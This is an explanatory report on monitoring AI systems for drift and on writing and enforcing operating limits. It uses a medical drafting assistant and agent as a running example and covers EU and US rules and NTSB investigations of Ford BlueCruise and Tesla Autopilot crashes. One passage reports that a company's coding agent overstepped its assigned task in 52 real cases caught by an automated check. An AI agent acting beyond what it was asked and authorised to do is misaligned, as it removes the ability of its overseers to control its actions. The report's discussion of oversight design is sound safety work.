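Often nobody knows yet whether a recent draft was right. A medicine that should have been stopped in March may cause a hospital admission in June. If it takes 90 days to find out whether a draft was right, the latest complete error rate describes the system as it was three months ago. Since then, the practice may have taken on the nursing home, or the supplier may have replaced the model twice. The errors found early may also be unrepresentative, because the most harmful ones tend to attract attention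 first.

Vela and colleagues also point out that automatic retraining needs constant access to recent correct answers and a reliable signal that retraining is due. Retraining can itself go wrong, for example when a model forgets what it learned earlier. For such reasons, many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

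An organisation can get results sooner by keeping a set of cases with known answers and running the system on them every week. This is the best way to notice that a supplier has changed something, because the cases stay the same.

The test set has to be large enough to detect a real decline. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 90%, two independent runs can differ by about 4 percentage points by chance, so a real fall of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from random variation. An organisation would need about 1,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, or fewer if it compares the two runs question by question.

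That comparison also shows changes that don't appear in a total. On the medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8% of the answers could therefore have gone from right to wrong while up to 4% went from wrong to right. A doctor who had learned which questions the model handled well would have had to relearn part of that.

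A fixed test set cannot detect a change in the world. If a health authority lowers the recommended dose of a medicine, the test will still mark the old dose as correct. The test will not show that patients in a nursing home take more medicines than the patients in the test cases. It must also run on the same product that people use, with the same instructions and settings. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

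### Comparing inputs: the population stability index

An organisation can compare today's inputs with the training data without knowing any right answers. A common measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides the inputs into groups, finds each group's share at training (*e*) and in use (*u*), and adds up one term per group:

index = sum of (*u* − *e*) × ln(*u* ÷ *e*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the doctor's practice groups patients by how many regular medicines they take, and the nursing home changes the share of patients in each group.

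| Regular medicines | Share at training | Share in use | Calculation | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) | 0.053 |
| 4 to 7 | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(1.00) | 0 |
| 8 or more | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) | 0.084 |

The terms add up to about 0.14. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as a small shift and one above 0.25 as a large shift, so 0.14 would count as moderate. These cut-offs are conventions, and analysts can't use them to tell whether the system has become less accurate.

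The effect on accuracy depends on how often the system errs in each group. The next table shows this effect for the same shift in patients under three hypothetical error patterns.

| Error rates in the three groups | Overall error at training | Overall error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2%, 5%, 14% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| 8%, 5%, 2% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

The index is 0.14 in every case, whether the error rate stays the same, rises or falls. The index can also be zero when the system has become much worse, for example after the recommended dose changes. A shift in inputs is therefore a reason to check accuracy soon, particularly in the groups that have grown, but checks are still needed when inputs have not shifted.

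### Using a control chart to separate decline from chance

Error rates vary from week to week even if nothing has changed. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps to tell chance from a real decline. The analyst plots each week's error rate around the usual rate and draws limits three standard errors above and below it:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the usual error rate and *n* is the number of outputs in each week's sample. If the drafting system normally errs in 5% of cases and a colleague checks 200 drafts a week, the limits are 0.4% and 9.6%. Finding 12 errors in a week (6%) is no cause for concern, but finding 20 (10%) is a reason to investigate because it exceeds the upper limit.

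Suppose the true error rate doubles to 10%. Each weekly sample of 200 then has slightly more than a 50% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the practice would usually notice within two or three weeks. With samples of 50, the limit rises to 14.2%, and the practice would need about eight weeks on average. If the error rate rises only to 7%, the practice would need about 14 weeks on average, even with samples of 200.

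Separate charts can show where a problem lies, unlike a single overall figure. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking accuracy, patient subgroups, missing data, the number of alerts, how often staff override the system and how quickly they respond. When a measure gets worse, the organisation can review, retrain, restrict or withdraw the system, depending on the risk.

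*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents and found that the monitoring in place had missed 53% of them. The sample is small and includes only failures that became public, so the true proportion could be very different. The paper also cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of tests while the variety of the system's outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

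### Monitoring by capability instead of by task

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and each would need its own test cases and charts. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose grouping the tasks by the ability they share, such as summarising, translating or extracting information. They argue that older medical models inevitably decline as patients become less like the training data. A general language model was not trained on one defined group of patients, so a hospital cannot assume that it will decline the same way. It may instead behave unpredictably when prompts, medical knowledge or the software around it change.

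In one illustration, a hospital uses the same model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from consultations and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern in one task alone. When the hospital looks at the omissions from all three tasks together, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and it can correct all three tasks at once.

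A hypothetical example shows why combining tasks can help. Suppose each task produces 400 outputs a month, and 2% of them normally omit information.

| | Expected omissions | Upper control limit | Shared fault | Fault in notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of hospital stays | 8 | 16.4 | 13 | 8 |
| Consultation notes | 8 | 16.4 | 13 | 18 |
| Discharge instructions | 8 | 16.4 | 14 | 8 |
| All three together | 24 | 38.5 | 40 | 34 |

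A fault that affects all three tasks crosses only the combined limit, but a fault in the consultation notes crosses only that task's own limit, because the two unaffected tasks dilute it in the total. A hospital that monitored only by capability would miss the second fault, so using both methods would be safer where errors could do serious harm. Kellogg and colleagues likewise expect very high-risk uses to need individual monitoring.

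The proposal is largely untested. Nobody has a complete list of capabilities, and many of the suggested measures need human reviewers. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that other language models could screen outputs and pass doubtful ones to people, but those models would also need regular checks. A hospital whose staff have lost the skill to work unaided may also find it hard to switch a system off after detecting a problem.

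### When a better model is worse at some tasks

Suppliers of language models often replace a model before its performance has had time to decline, and the replacement is often better. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the code containing the idle-session bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. A language-model product that has been on the market for three years may therefore be far more capable than it was at launch, unlike the models that Vela and colleagues simulated, which were left unchanged.

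A new model can be better on average and still be worse in some cases. Opus 4.7 wrote longer answers than its predecessor, and the instruction Anthropic added to shorten them made its coding worse. Suppose a new model raises the drafting system's accuracy from 95% to 97% on the 90% of drafts that are routine, but lowers it from 85% to 75% on the 10% for patients with kidney disease. Overall accuracy rises from 94.0% to 94.8%, but a quarter of the drafts for kidney patients are now wrong.

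A doctor who judges the system by its routine drafts could easily miss the change. Before switching, her practice could run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results for each group of patients. It could also ask the supplier to keep it on a fixed version for a while, but that only postpones the comparison. In 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months.

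## How operating limits are written and enforced

A practice that finds that a quarter of its drafts for kidney patients are wrong can stop using the system for those patients. This protects them only if the software can recognise who has kidney disease, someone or something then withholds the draft, and a doctor has time to write the reply instead. A usable limit therefore has four parts:

- the condition in which the system may operate;
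- a way to detect that a case is outside this condition, or soon will be;
- the person or mechanism that acts when this happens;
- the fallback, meaning what happens to the task next.

In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins similarly advises developers of automated vehicles to define the operating conditions, then show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

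### The operational design domain in automated driving

SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, provides the best-developed vocabulary for such limits. It defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function", as BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes it. These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples: a feature that works only in slow freeway traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings, and a driverless vehicle that works only within a defined area, in daylight and at up to 25 mph.

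The standard also sorts driving systems into levels, which determine who acts when a system reaches the limits of its domain. The table summarises three levels from iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a technical equivalent of the 2021 edition of J3016.

| Level | Who drives within the domain | Who responds at its edge | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
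| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises | The driver | The driver takes over |
| 3 | The system | The system asks the user to take over | The user drives on or stops the car |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system brings the car to a stable stop |

The standard's term for the stable stop is "minimal risk condition". A Level 5 system has no limits on where it can drive, so it needs no fallback for leaving its domain, but it still needs one for faults.

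Level 3 depends most on a good handover. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the user to take over. In five seconds at 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres. During that time the user, who had no duty to watch the road until then, has to look up, understand the situation and take control. If the user does not respond, some vehicles stop in their path.

At Level 2, the driver has to notice problems without being prompted. The standard does not count a brief lapse caused by the system's design limits as a system failure, so a car can misread a bend while working as its designers expected. The levels also describe what people are supposed to do. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, so the label "Level 2" is not evidence that anyone is supervising the car.

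It is difficult to describe operating conditions at the right level of detail. If developers leave out an important condition, they may never test it. Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright, low sunlight, so the domain should describe the lighting. But a very detailed description can become too large to use. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where tests or experience show that it matters. The practice could, for example, start with "adults on repeat prescriptions" and add a limit on the number of medicines after it finds more errors among the nursing home's residents.

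### A limit in the manual and a limit in the machine

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. After a fatal crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the owner's manual recommended Autopilot only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce this limit (Fortune, 2017). The board recommended making such systems unavailable on roads where their use is inappropriate (Bloomberg, 2017).

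The manual stated the condition and left the other three parts to the driver. An enforced limit could compare the car's position with a map and prevent the system from starting on the wrong kind of road. Tesla's changes after the crash fell between these two approaches. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* describes a shorter wait, now affected by the type of road, before the car warns a driver whose hands are off the wheel. Adjusting the warning by road type would not by itself keep the system off unsuitable roads.

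A system that enforces a limit using an outdated map may refuse to work on a suitable road, and one that switches off without warning on a bend could cause a crash. It is usually safer for a system to refuse to start than to stop halfway. A limit written in a manual can cover conditions that the machine cannot detect, such as whether the driver understands the system. But people must remember and obey that limit while the machine appears to be working well, which is when theories of complacency predict that they will pay least attention.

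### An example limit for a language-model assistant

The doctor's practice could write the limits of its drafting system in the same four parts.

| Condition | Detection | Who or what acts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is 18 or over | Date of birth in the record | Ordinary software blocks the request before the model receives it | The doctor writes the reply |
| The patient has no kidney disease | Diagnosis list and latest blood tests | The same software | The doctor writes the reply and sees why the system stopped |
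| The request is for a medicine the patient already takes | The model identifies the medicine, and the software looks for it in the record | The software withholds the draft if there is no match | A member of staff asks the patient what they need |
| Errors stay below an agreed level | A colleague audits 200 drafts a week | The practice manager restricts or stops drafting | Doctors check every draft or write every reply |

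The limits in the first two rows do not depend on the model's judgement, so a persuasive message from a patient cannot change the outcome. The third depends partly on the model, which could misread the request. The last applies to the whole system rather than a single patient.

Different people may therefore have to act. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight by developers and others who look for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight to enforce rules and contracts. The doctor can reject one draft, but she may have no authority to withdraw the system. If the practice holds her responsible for the system's overall error rate without giving her that authority, it creates what they call an illusion of human control.

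A limit works only when the software detects the cases it covers. In an earlier example, kidney patients accounted for 100 of every 1,000 drafts and 23 of the 50 errors. A limit that caught every kidney patient would prevent all 23. If the software checked only the diagnosis list and a fifth of these patients had no diagnosis recorded, 20 of them would still receive drafts, with four or five errors among them. A doctor who believes that the software excludes every kidney patient has less reason to look for the disease in the records of those it missed, so the practice should tell her both what the limit covers and how often it fails.

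### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. It separates providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, which use it in their work. Several of its articles correspond to parts of a limit:

| Article | Duty | Part of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers state the purpose, the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it | Condition |
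| 14 | Providers enable overseers to detect problems, override outputs and stop the system safely | Detection, action and fallback |
| 15 | Providers declare accuracy levels and keep performance consistent throughout the system's life | Condition |
| 26 | Deployers assign competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that it may present a risk as the Act defines it | Detection and action |
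| 72 | Providers collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Detection |

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". This matters for the kidney patients because a correct figure of 95% for all drafts would not warn the doctor about them. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. It says backup or fail-safe plans may be part of making a system robust.

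*Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically. Like a general warning, this does not show them which output is wrong. The article also includes stronger measures, such as a stop button that halts the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

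*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The drafting system's supplier can explain over-reliance in its instructions, but the practice decides how many drafts the doctor must approve between appointments. *Article 26* requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and "necessary support", which could include time. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a practice could formally comply while setting a workload that makes it impossible for the doctor to check the drafts.

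Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as some in employment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
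| Products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties in Article 72, on monitoring after sale, may already apply on a literal reading, but they probably cover little until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. The postponed sections include the classification rules.

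Under the amendment, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, as the law firm Steptoe explains, but providers must still have a plan. The amended *Article 72* instead requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Providers that wait for the guidance will have little time to find out whether they can get the correct answers needed to measure accuracy in use.

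### US rules for medical devices that change

A limit can also restrict how a system changes. In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes three parts: the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one, though changes outside the plan may need one.

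How well such a plan protects patients depends on its tests. In the earlier example, a new model raised the drafting system's overall accuracy but made it worse for kidney patients. A plan that required only a better average would allow the update, while one that also required no decline in any named group of patients would block it, and the supplier would keep the old version. The manufacturer also has to control when the model changes, which is difficult if the product uses another company's language model that can change without notice.

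A plan of this kind covers changes the manufacturer makes on purpose, but drift can occur even when the manufacturer changes nothing. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its questions covered ways to detect drift, the results that should trigger a response, and how people's use of a device affects its performance. The request created no new duties for manufacturers.

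### Deciding how inaccurate is too inaccurate

UK financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service could tolerate. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes that these tolerances cover whether a service is correct as well as whether it is available. In his example, a model that assesses credit applications becomes less accurate when the firm begins to serve a new kind of customer. The model still answers every application on time, so a tolerance that counts only hours of interruption would not be exceeded.

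Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance "how bad is too bad", monitor the service, and switch to a fallback when it reaches that point. The proposal comes from a single-author preprint with invented examples, and it lets each firm set its own limit.

The level chosen for a limit also affects how often it stops a system that is working normally. Suppose the doctor's practice says its drafting system has failed if 10% of drafts are wrong, twice the usual rate, and a colleague audits 200 drafts a week.

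| Errors in the sample that trigger the fallback | Chance of triggering it in a week if 5% of drafts are wrong | Chance if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 53% |
| 15 or more | 8% | 91% |

If the practice set the trigger at the tolerance of 20 errors, it would miss a failed system in nearly half of all weeks. With a trigger of 15, it would usually notice the failure within a week, but it would also interrupt a normal system about four weeks a year.

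How much of doctors' time those interruptions take depends on the fallback. If the practice handles 500 requests a week and a doctor takes 10 minutes to write each reply, stopping the system completely takes 83 hours of doctors' time a week. Checking every draft takes 25 hours if each check takes 3 minutes. The practice could therefore require full checks after 15 errors and stop the system only after 20.

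Shelby argues that an unstaffed fallback is "not a control". People must still know how to do the work without the AI and practise it often enough to stay competent. If a medical practice has cut doctors' hours because the system saves time, or if its doctors can no longer work out a difficult dose, it has a written fallback that it cannot use. Shelby also notes that firms will find it harder to monitor a model they access through an outside supplier's interface.

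### Limits on what an agent can do

With an agent, harm can occur before anyone reads its output, so its limits have to cover actions as well as answers. Suppose the practice replaces the drafting system with an agent that reads requests, updates records and sends prescriptions to the pharmacy. It could combine four kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Task scope | Today's requests for repeat prescriptions, and nothing else |
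| Permissions | Access to read medicines lists and save drafts, but not to delete records |
| Caps | No more than 50 requests or 30 minutes in a run, with a maximum spend on computing |
| Actions that always need a person | Sending a prescription or changing a dose |

These limits differ in how much they depend on the agent. If the scope exists only as an instruction, the agent has to interpret and follow it. A permission works even if the agent misunderstands its task, because the record system blocks deletions from any account that isn't allowed to make them. Shelby recommends giving AI components narrow access that expires quickly and restricting which outside systems they can contact.

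A cap on the number of actions can stop a faulty agent even if no one has noticed the error. Suppose the agent takes one action every 10 seconds from 2 a.m. until staff arrive at 8 a.m. Without a cap, it could take 2,160 actions, but a cap of 50 would stop it after about eight minutes. Those 50 actions could still be harmful, and a very low cap would interrupt useful work so often that staff might raise it.

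Requiring approval only for serious actions reduces the number of prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, about 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, so a rule that covered only those would produce about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. But fewer prompts would not guarantee careful review. In the company's test of approval prompts, people blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers also need enough information to judge the action. For a dose change, for example, they need the old dose, the new dose and the reason.

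The fallback needs more thought for an agent than for a drafting tool, because stopping at once may leave a task half done. If the agent stops after cancelling a patient's old prescription but before issuing the new one, the patient could run out of medicine. The practice could require the agent to prepare both changes for a doctor to approve together. The old prescription would then still be in place if the agent reached its cap halfway through.

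### Limits in the model's own behaviour

Because nobody can write a rule for every request, developers also train models to recognise and respect limits. Some publish documents that describe the behaviour they intend. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) and the *Model Spec* (OpenAI) both cover uncertainty, scope and users' dependence on AI.

Anthropic wants its model Claude to express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports, and to handle the limits of its expertise responsibly. OpenAI ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A model can follow this ranking only if it has some idea of when it is wrong.

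Anthropic expects Claude to stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do, as a conscientious employee would. Claude should take particular care before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI describes an agreed scope of autonomy for agents, which covers the sub-goals they may pursue and the side effects and costs that are acceptable. The scope must also include a time when activity ends unless someone renews it.

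The passages on dependence are mostly about lasting habits rather than accepting a single wrong answer. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who wants to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. OpenAI wants its models to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Neither approach would necessarily help the doctor, who might endorse her reliance on the drafting system while missing its errors.

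Limits that the model applies itself can cover situations that no administrator foresaw, but the model has to detect the boundary with the same abilities that may be failing. For example, a model limited to repeat prescriptions will process a new one if it mistakes it for a repeat. If the model missed 10% of cases outside its limits and an outside check also missed 10%, together they would miss 1% if they failed independently, but 10% if they failed on the same cases.

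A model may also overstep the task it has been given. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions, all of them cases where its coding agent had overstepped while working for the company's own staff. These cases suggest that instructions and training may not be enough to keep a capable model within its limits, although they do not show how often an agent oversteps.

### Whether a general-purpose system has a boundary

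The main objection to operating limits for language models is that nobody knows where their competence ends. An engineer can say that a car should not drive itself in snow, but a chatbot accepts almost any request. Companies sell many of these assistants with no limits on where they can be used, as with Level 5 driving automation, but ask users to supervise them as they would a Level 2 system.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence, from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic tasks within GPT-4's abilities, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because solving it required combining spreadsheet figures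 with details from interviews. Consultants without AI solved it 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received a short introduction to using it.

Both kinds of work were ordinary consulting, so a rule such as "use AI only for consulting tasks" would not have separated them. The introduction also did not teach people to recognise the boundary, at least in this one task. The experiment used a model from 2023, so the exact boundary is out of date. Newer models may find the same problem easy and fail at others.

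One reply is that an organisation needs to know only the part of the boundary it uses. The doctor's practice can test a language model on repeat prescriptions for adults, permit that use, and exclude any other use until it has tested that too. Developers of automated vehicles work in a similar way. Hawkins notes that no published list of road conditions is presented as complete, but developers can still define a domain, test it and narrow it when problems appear.

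Limiting a system to approved uses works better for a product with one purpose than for a chatbot on every employee's computer. A firm can list the approved uses, but the software may be unable to tell an approved request from a similar one that is much harder. A long list of exclusions also removes much of the benefit of a general tool, and employees may use personal accounts instead.

Limits on actions avoid part of the problem, because they don't require anyone to predict which answers will be wrong. An agent with no access to the pharmacy cannot send a prescription, whatever errors it makes. Such limits do less for advice, because a consultant needs no special permission to copy a wrong recommendation into a report. For advice, the organisation still has to test the system on the tasks it cares about.

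Operating limits that change with the model also have to expire. The practice could treat each permission as valid only for the model version it tested, and rerun its cases when the supplier announces a change or its weekly test set gives different results. It would then open some tasks to the model because the model had improved, and return others to the doctor.

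## Incident investigations: what failed when limits or checks failed

An investigation can show which part of a limit was missing when someone got hurt. Investigators reconstruct a single event from recorded data, documents and interviews, sometimes to a fraction of a second. They can find things that usage logs rarely capture, such as an alert that worked as designed but had no effect.

### Two fatal crashes in Ford cars

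*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes eight days apart in early 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. On certain highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitors where they look.

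In San Antonio, Texas, a driver was following directions to a charging station at night. His Ford was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Another car had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. In Philadelphia, a driver was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Her Ford hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down vehicle, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

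The NTSB attributes the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, that stemmed from over-reliance on BlueCruise. It attributes the Philadelphia crash to alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, that also stemmed from over-reliance. The NTSB also lists factors other than the Ford drivers' attention. In San Antonio, the Ford could not detect and respond to the stopped car, whose driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise's design allowed the excessive speed.

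### Attention alerts that a glance could reset

BlueCruise alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. The timer restarts whenever the camera detects a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked as follows:

| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
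| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver watched the road for one second out of five, but the system classified him as attentive and gave no further alert. During his longest look at the screen, the car travelled more than 50 metres. Under this rule, a driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds, with his eyes off the road 96% of the time, and never receive an alert.

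Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must alert the driver when a single look away lasts three seconds, or when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so such a system would probably have given him an extra alert, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds in between.

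Another alert might not have prevented the crash. The driver had already received two, which got him to look up but not to keep watching long enough to recognise a stopped car. His eyes were back on the screen within seconds of the last one.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators seated another driver in the same position with a phone, the system consistently recorded looks at the phone as looks at the road. The NTSB concluded that she could have used her phone without triggering an alert.

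In both cars, the software used the direction of the driver's eyes as a measure of attention, but a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. These failures differ from alert fatigue. Similarly, a doctor's click on "approve" is weak evidence that she read the draft.

### A limit on roads, but not on speed

Ford did enforce one limit, which restricts hands-free BlueCruise to highways that the company has approved and mapped in detail. The NTSB calls this a beneficial safeguard because it does not depend on the driver's compliance. The limit worked as intended, and both crashes happened on roads where the system was allowed to operate, but the system's operational design domain left out other conditions that mattered.

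| Condition | What BlueCruise allowed |
|---|---|
| High speed | Hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, although above 65 mph the cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never seen moving |
| Work zones | Hands-free driving, unless closed or narrowed lanes prevented it |
| Speed limits | Speeding, because the function that follows posted limits was optional and drivers could set it up to 20 mph above them |
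| Emergency braking | Drivers could switch it off while BlueCruise was running, although neither driver did |

Ford set the 65 mph rule because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and sudden braking on a fast road is dangerous. The owner's manual did not specifically tell drivers about the rule. Emergency braking remained as a backup, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to respond to a stopped car in conditions like those of the two crashes. Drivers were therefore the main protection against stopped cars at the speeds where they had the least time to react.

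The NTSB's calculations show how much a speed limit could matter. A new federal standard will require cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph. A car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would still crash, but at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. In the Philadelphia work zone, the standard would have required a car keeping to 45 mph to avoid the collision.

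### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked Ford to change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that it:

- alerts drivers to repeated short distractions;
- distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone;
- works only with emergency braking switched on;
- restricts speeding according to traffic, the road and the system's abilities.

The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to require better driver monitoring and data recording in all new cars with Level 2 systems. The NTSB had been asking for better recording since 2017, but NHTSA dropped a planned proposal on the subject in 2025.

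Ford emphasised that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reports. Ford told CNN that it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to KTVZ. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that Ford has repeatedly said BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention.

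Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings. Ford intended the attention timer to reset when it did and the cruise control to ignore stopped vehicles at the speeds where it did. The crashes could have happened without any part breaking, so a search for defective equipment would have missed the design problems the NTSB identified.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot had shown the same problem earlier. The NTSB found that in the fatal 2016 crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. NHTSA later began an investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles (Electrek, *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy*, 2024). The investigation came to cover roughly 1,000 crashes (ABC17 News, *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s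 recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*), at least 13 of which involved deaths (IoT World Today, *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*).

NHTSA concluded that, in certain circumstances, Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every US model with Autopilot and sent out a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five problems the update was meant to address.

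| Problem | Tesla's remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting under which accidentally overriding the steering also switches off speed control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can start Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls off the highway |
| Drivers may disengage as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after it starts |
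| Drivers may stop supervising later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on the car's camera |
| Alerts may not be prominent enough | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

Six years after the NTSB recommended keeping systems like Autopilot off unsuitable roads, Tesla's update still let drivers start Autopilot on them. The one-week suspension was closer to an operating limit, because it gave drivers a reason to respond to the alerts and took Autopilot away from those who repeatedly did not.

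Tesla agreed to the recall but, according to Electrek, made clear in its defect notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings.

### Whether Tesla's added alerts worked

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of the recall. Its letter to Tesla gives several reasons for doubt:

- NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental override of the steering.
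- With the camera inside the car covered, NHTSA's testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
- The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving.
- Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the letter as evidence that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that he accused Tesla of attempting "the least possible remedy".

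The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it helped. It might have halved the crash rate if there had been 40 such crashes over the same distance beforehand, or made no difference if there had been 20. NHTSA asked Tesla for the data it would need to assess the effect, including the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the update and the weekly number of hands-on-wheel warnings. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion by October 2026.

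NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 affected cars, or 98.8%, received the software update. This is a high completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

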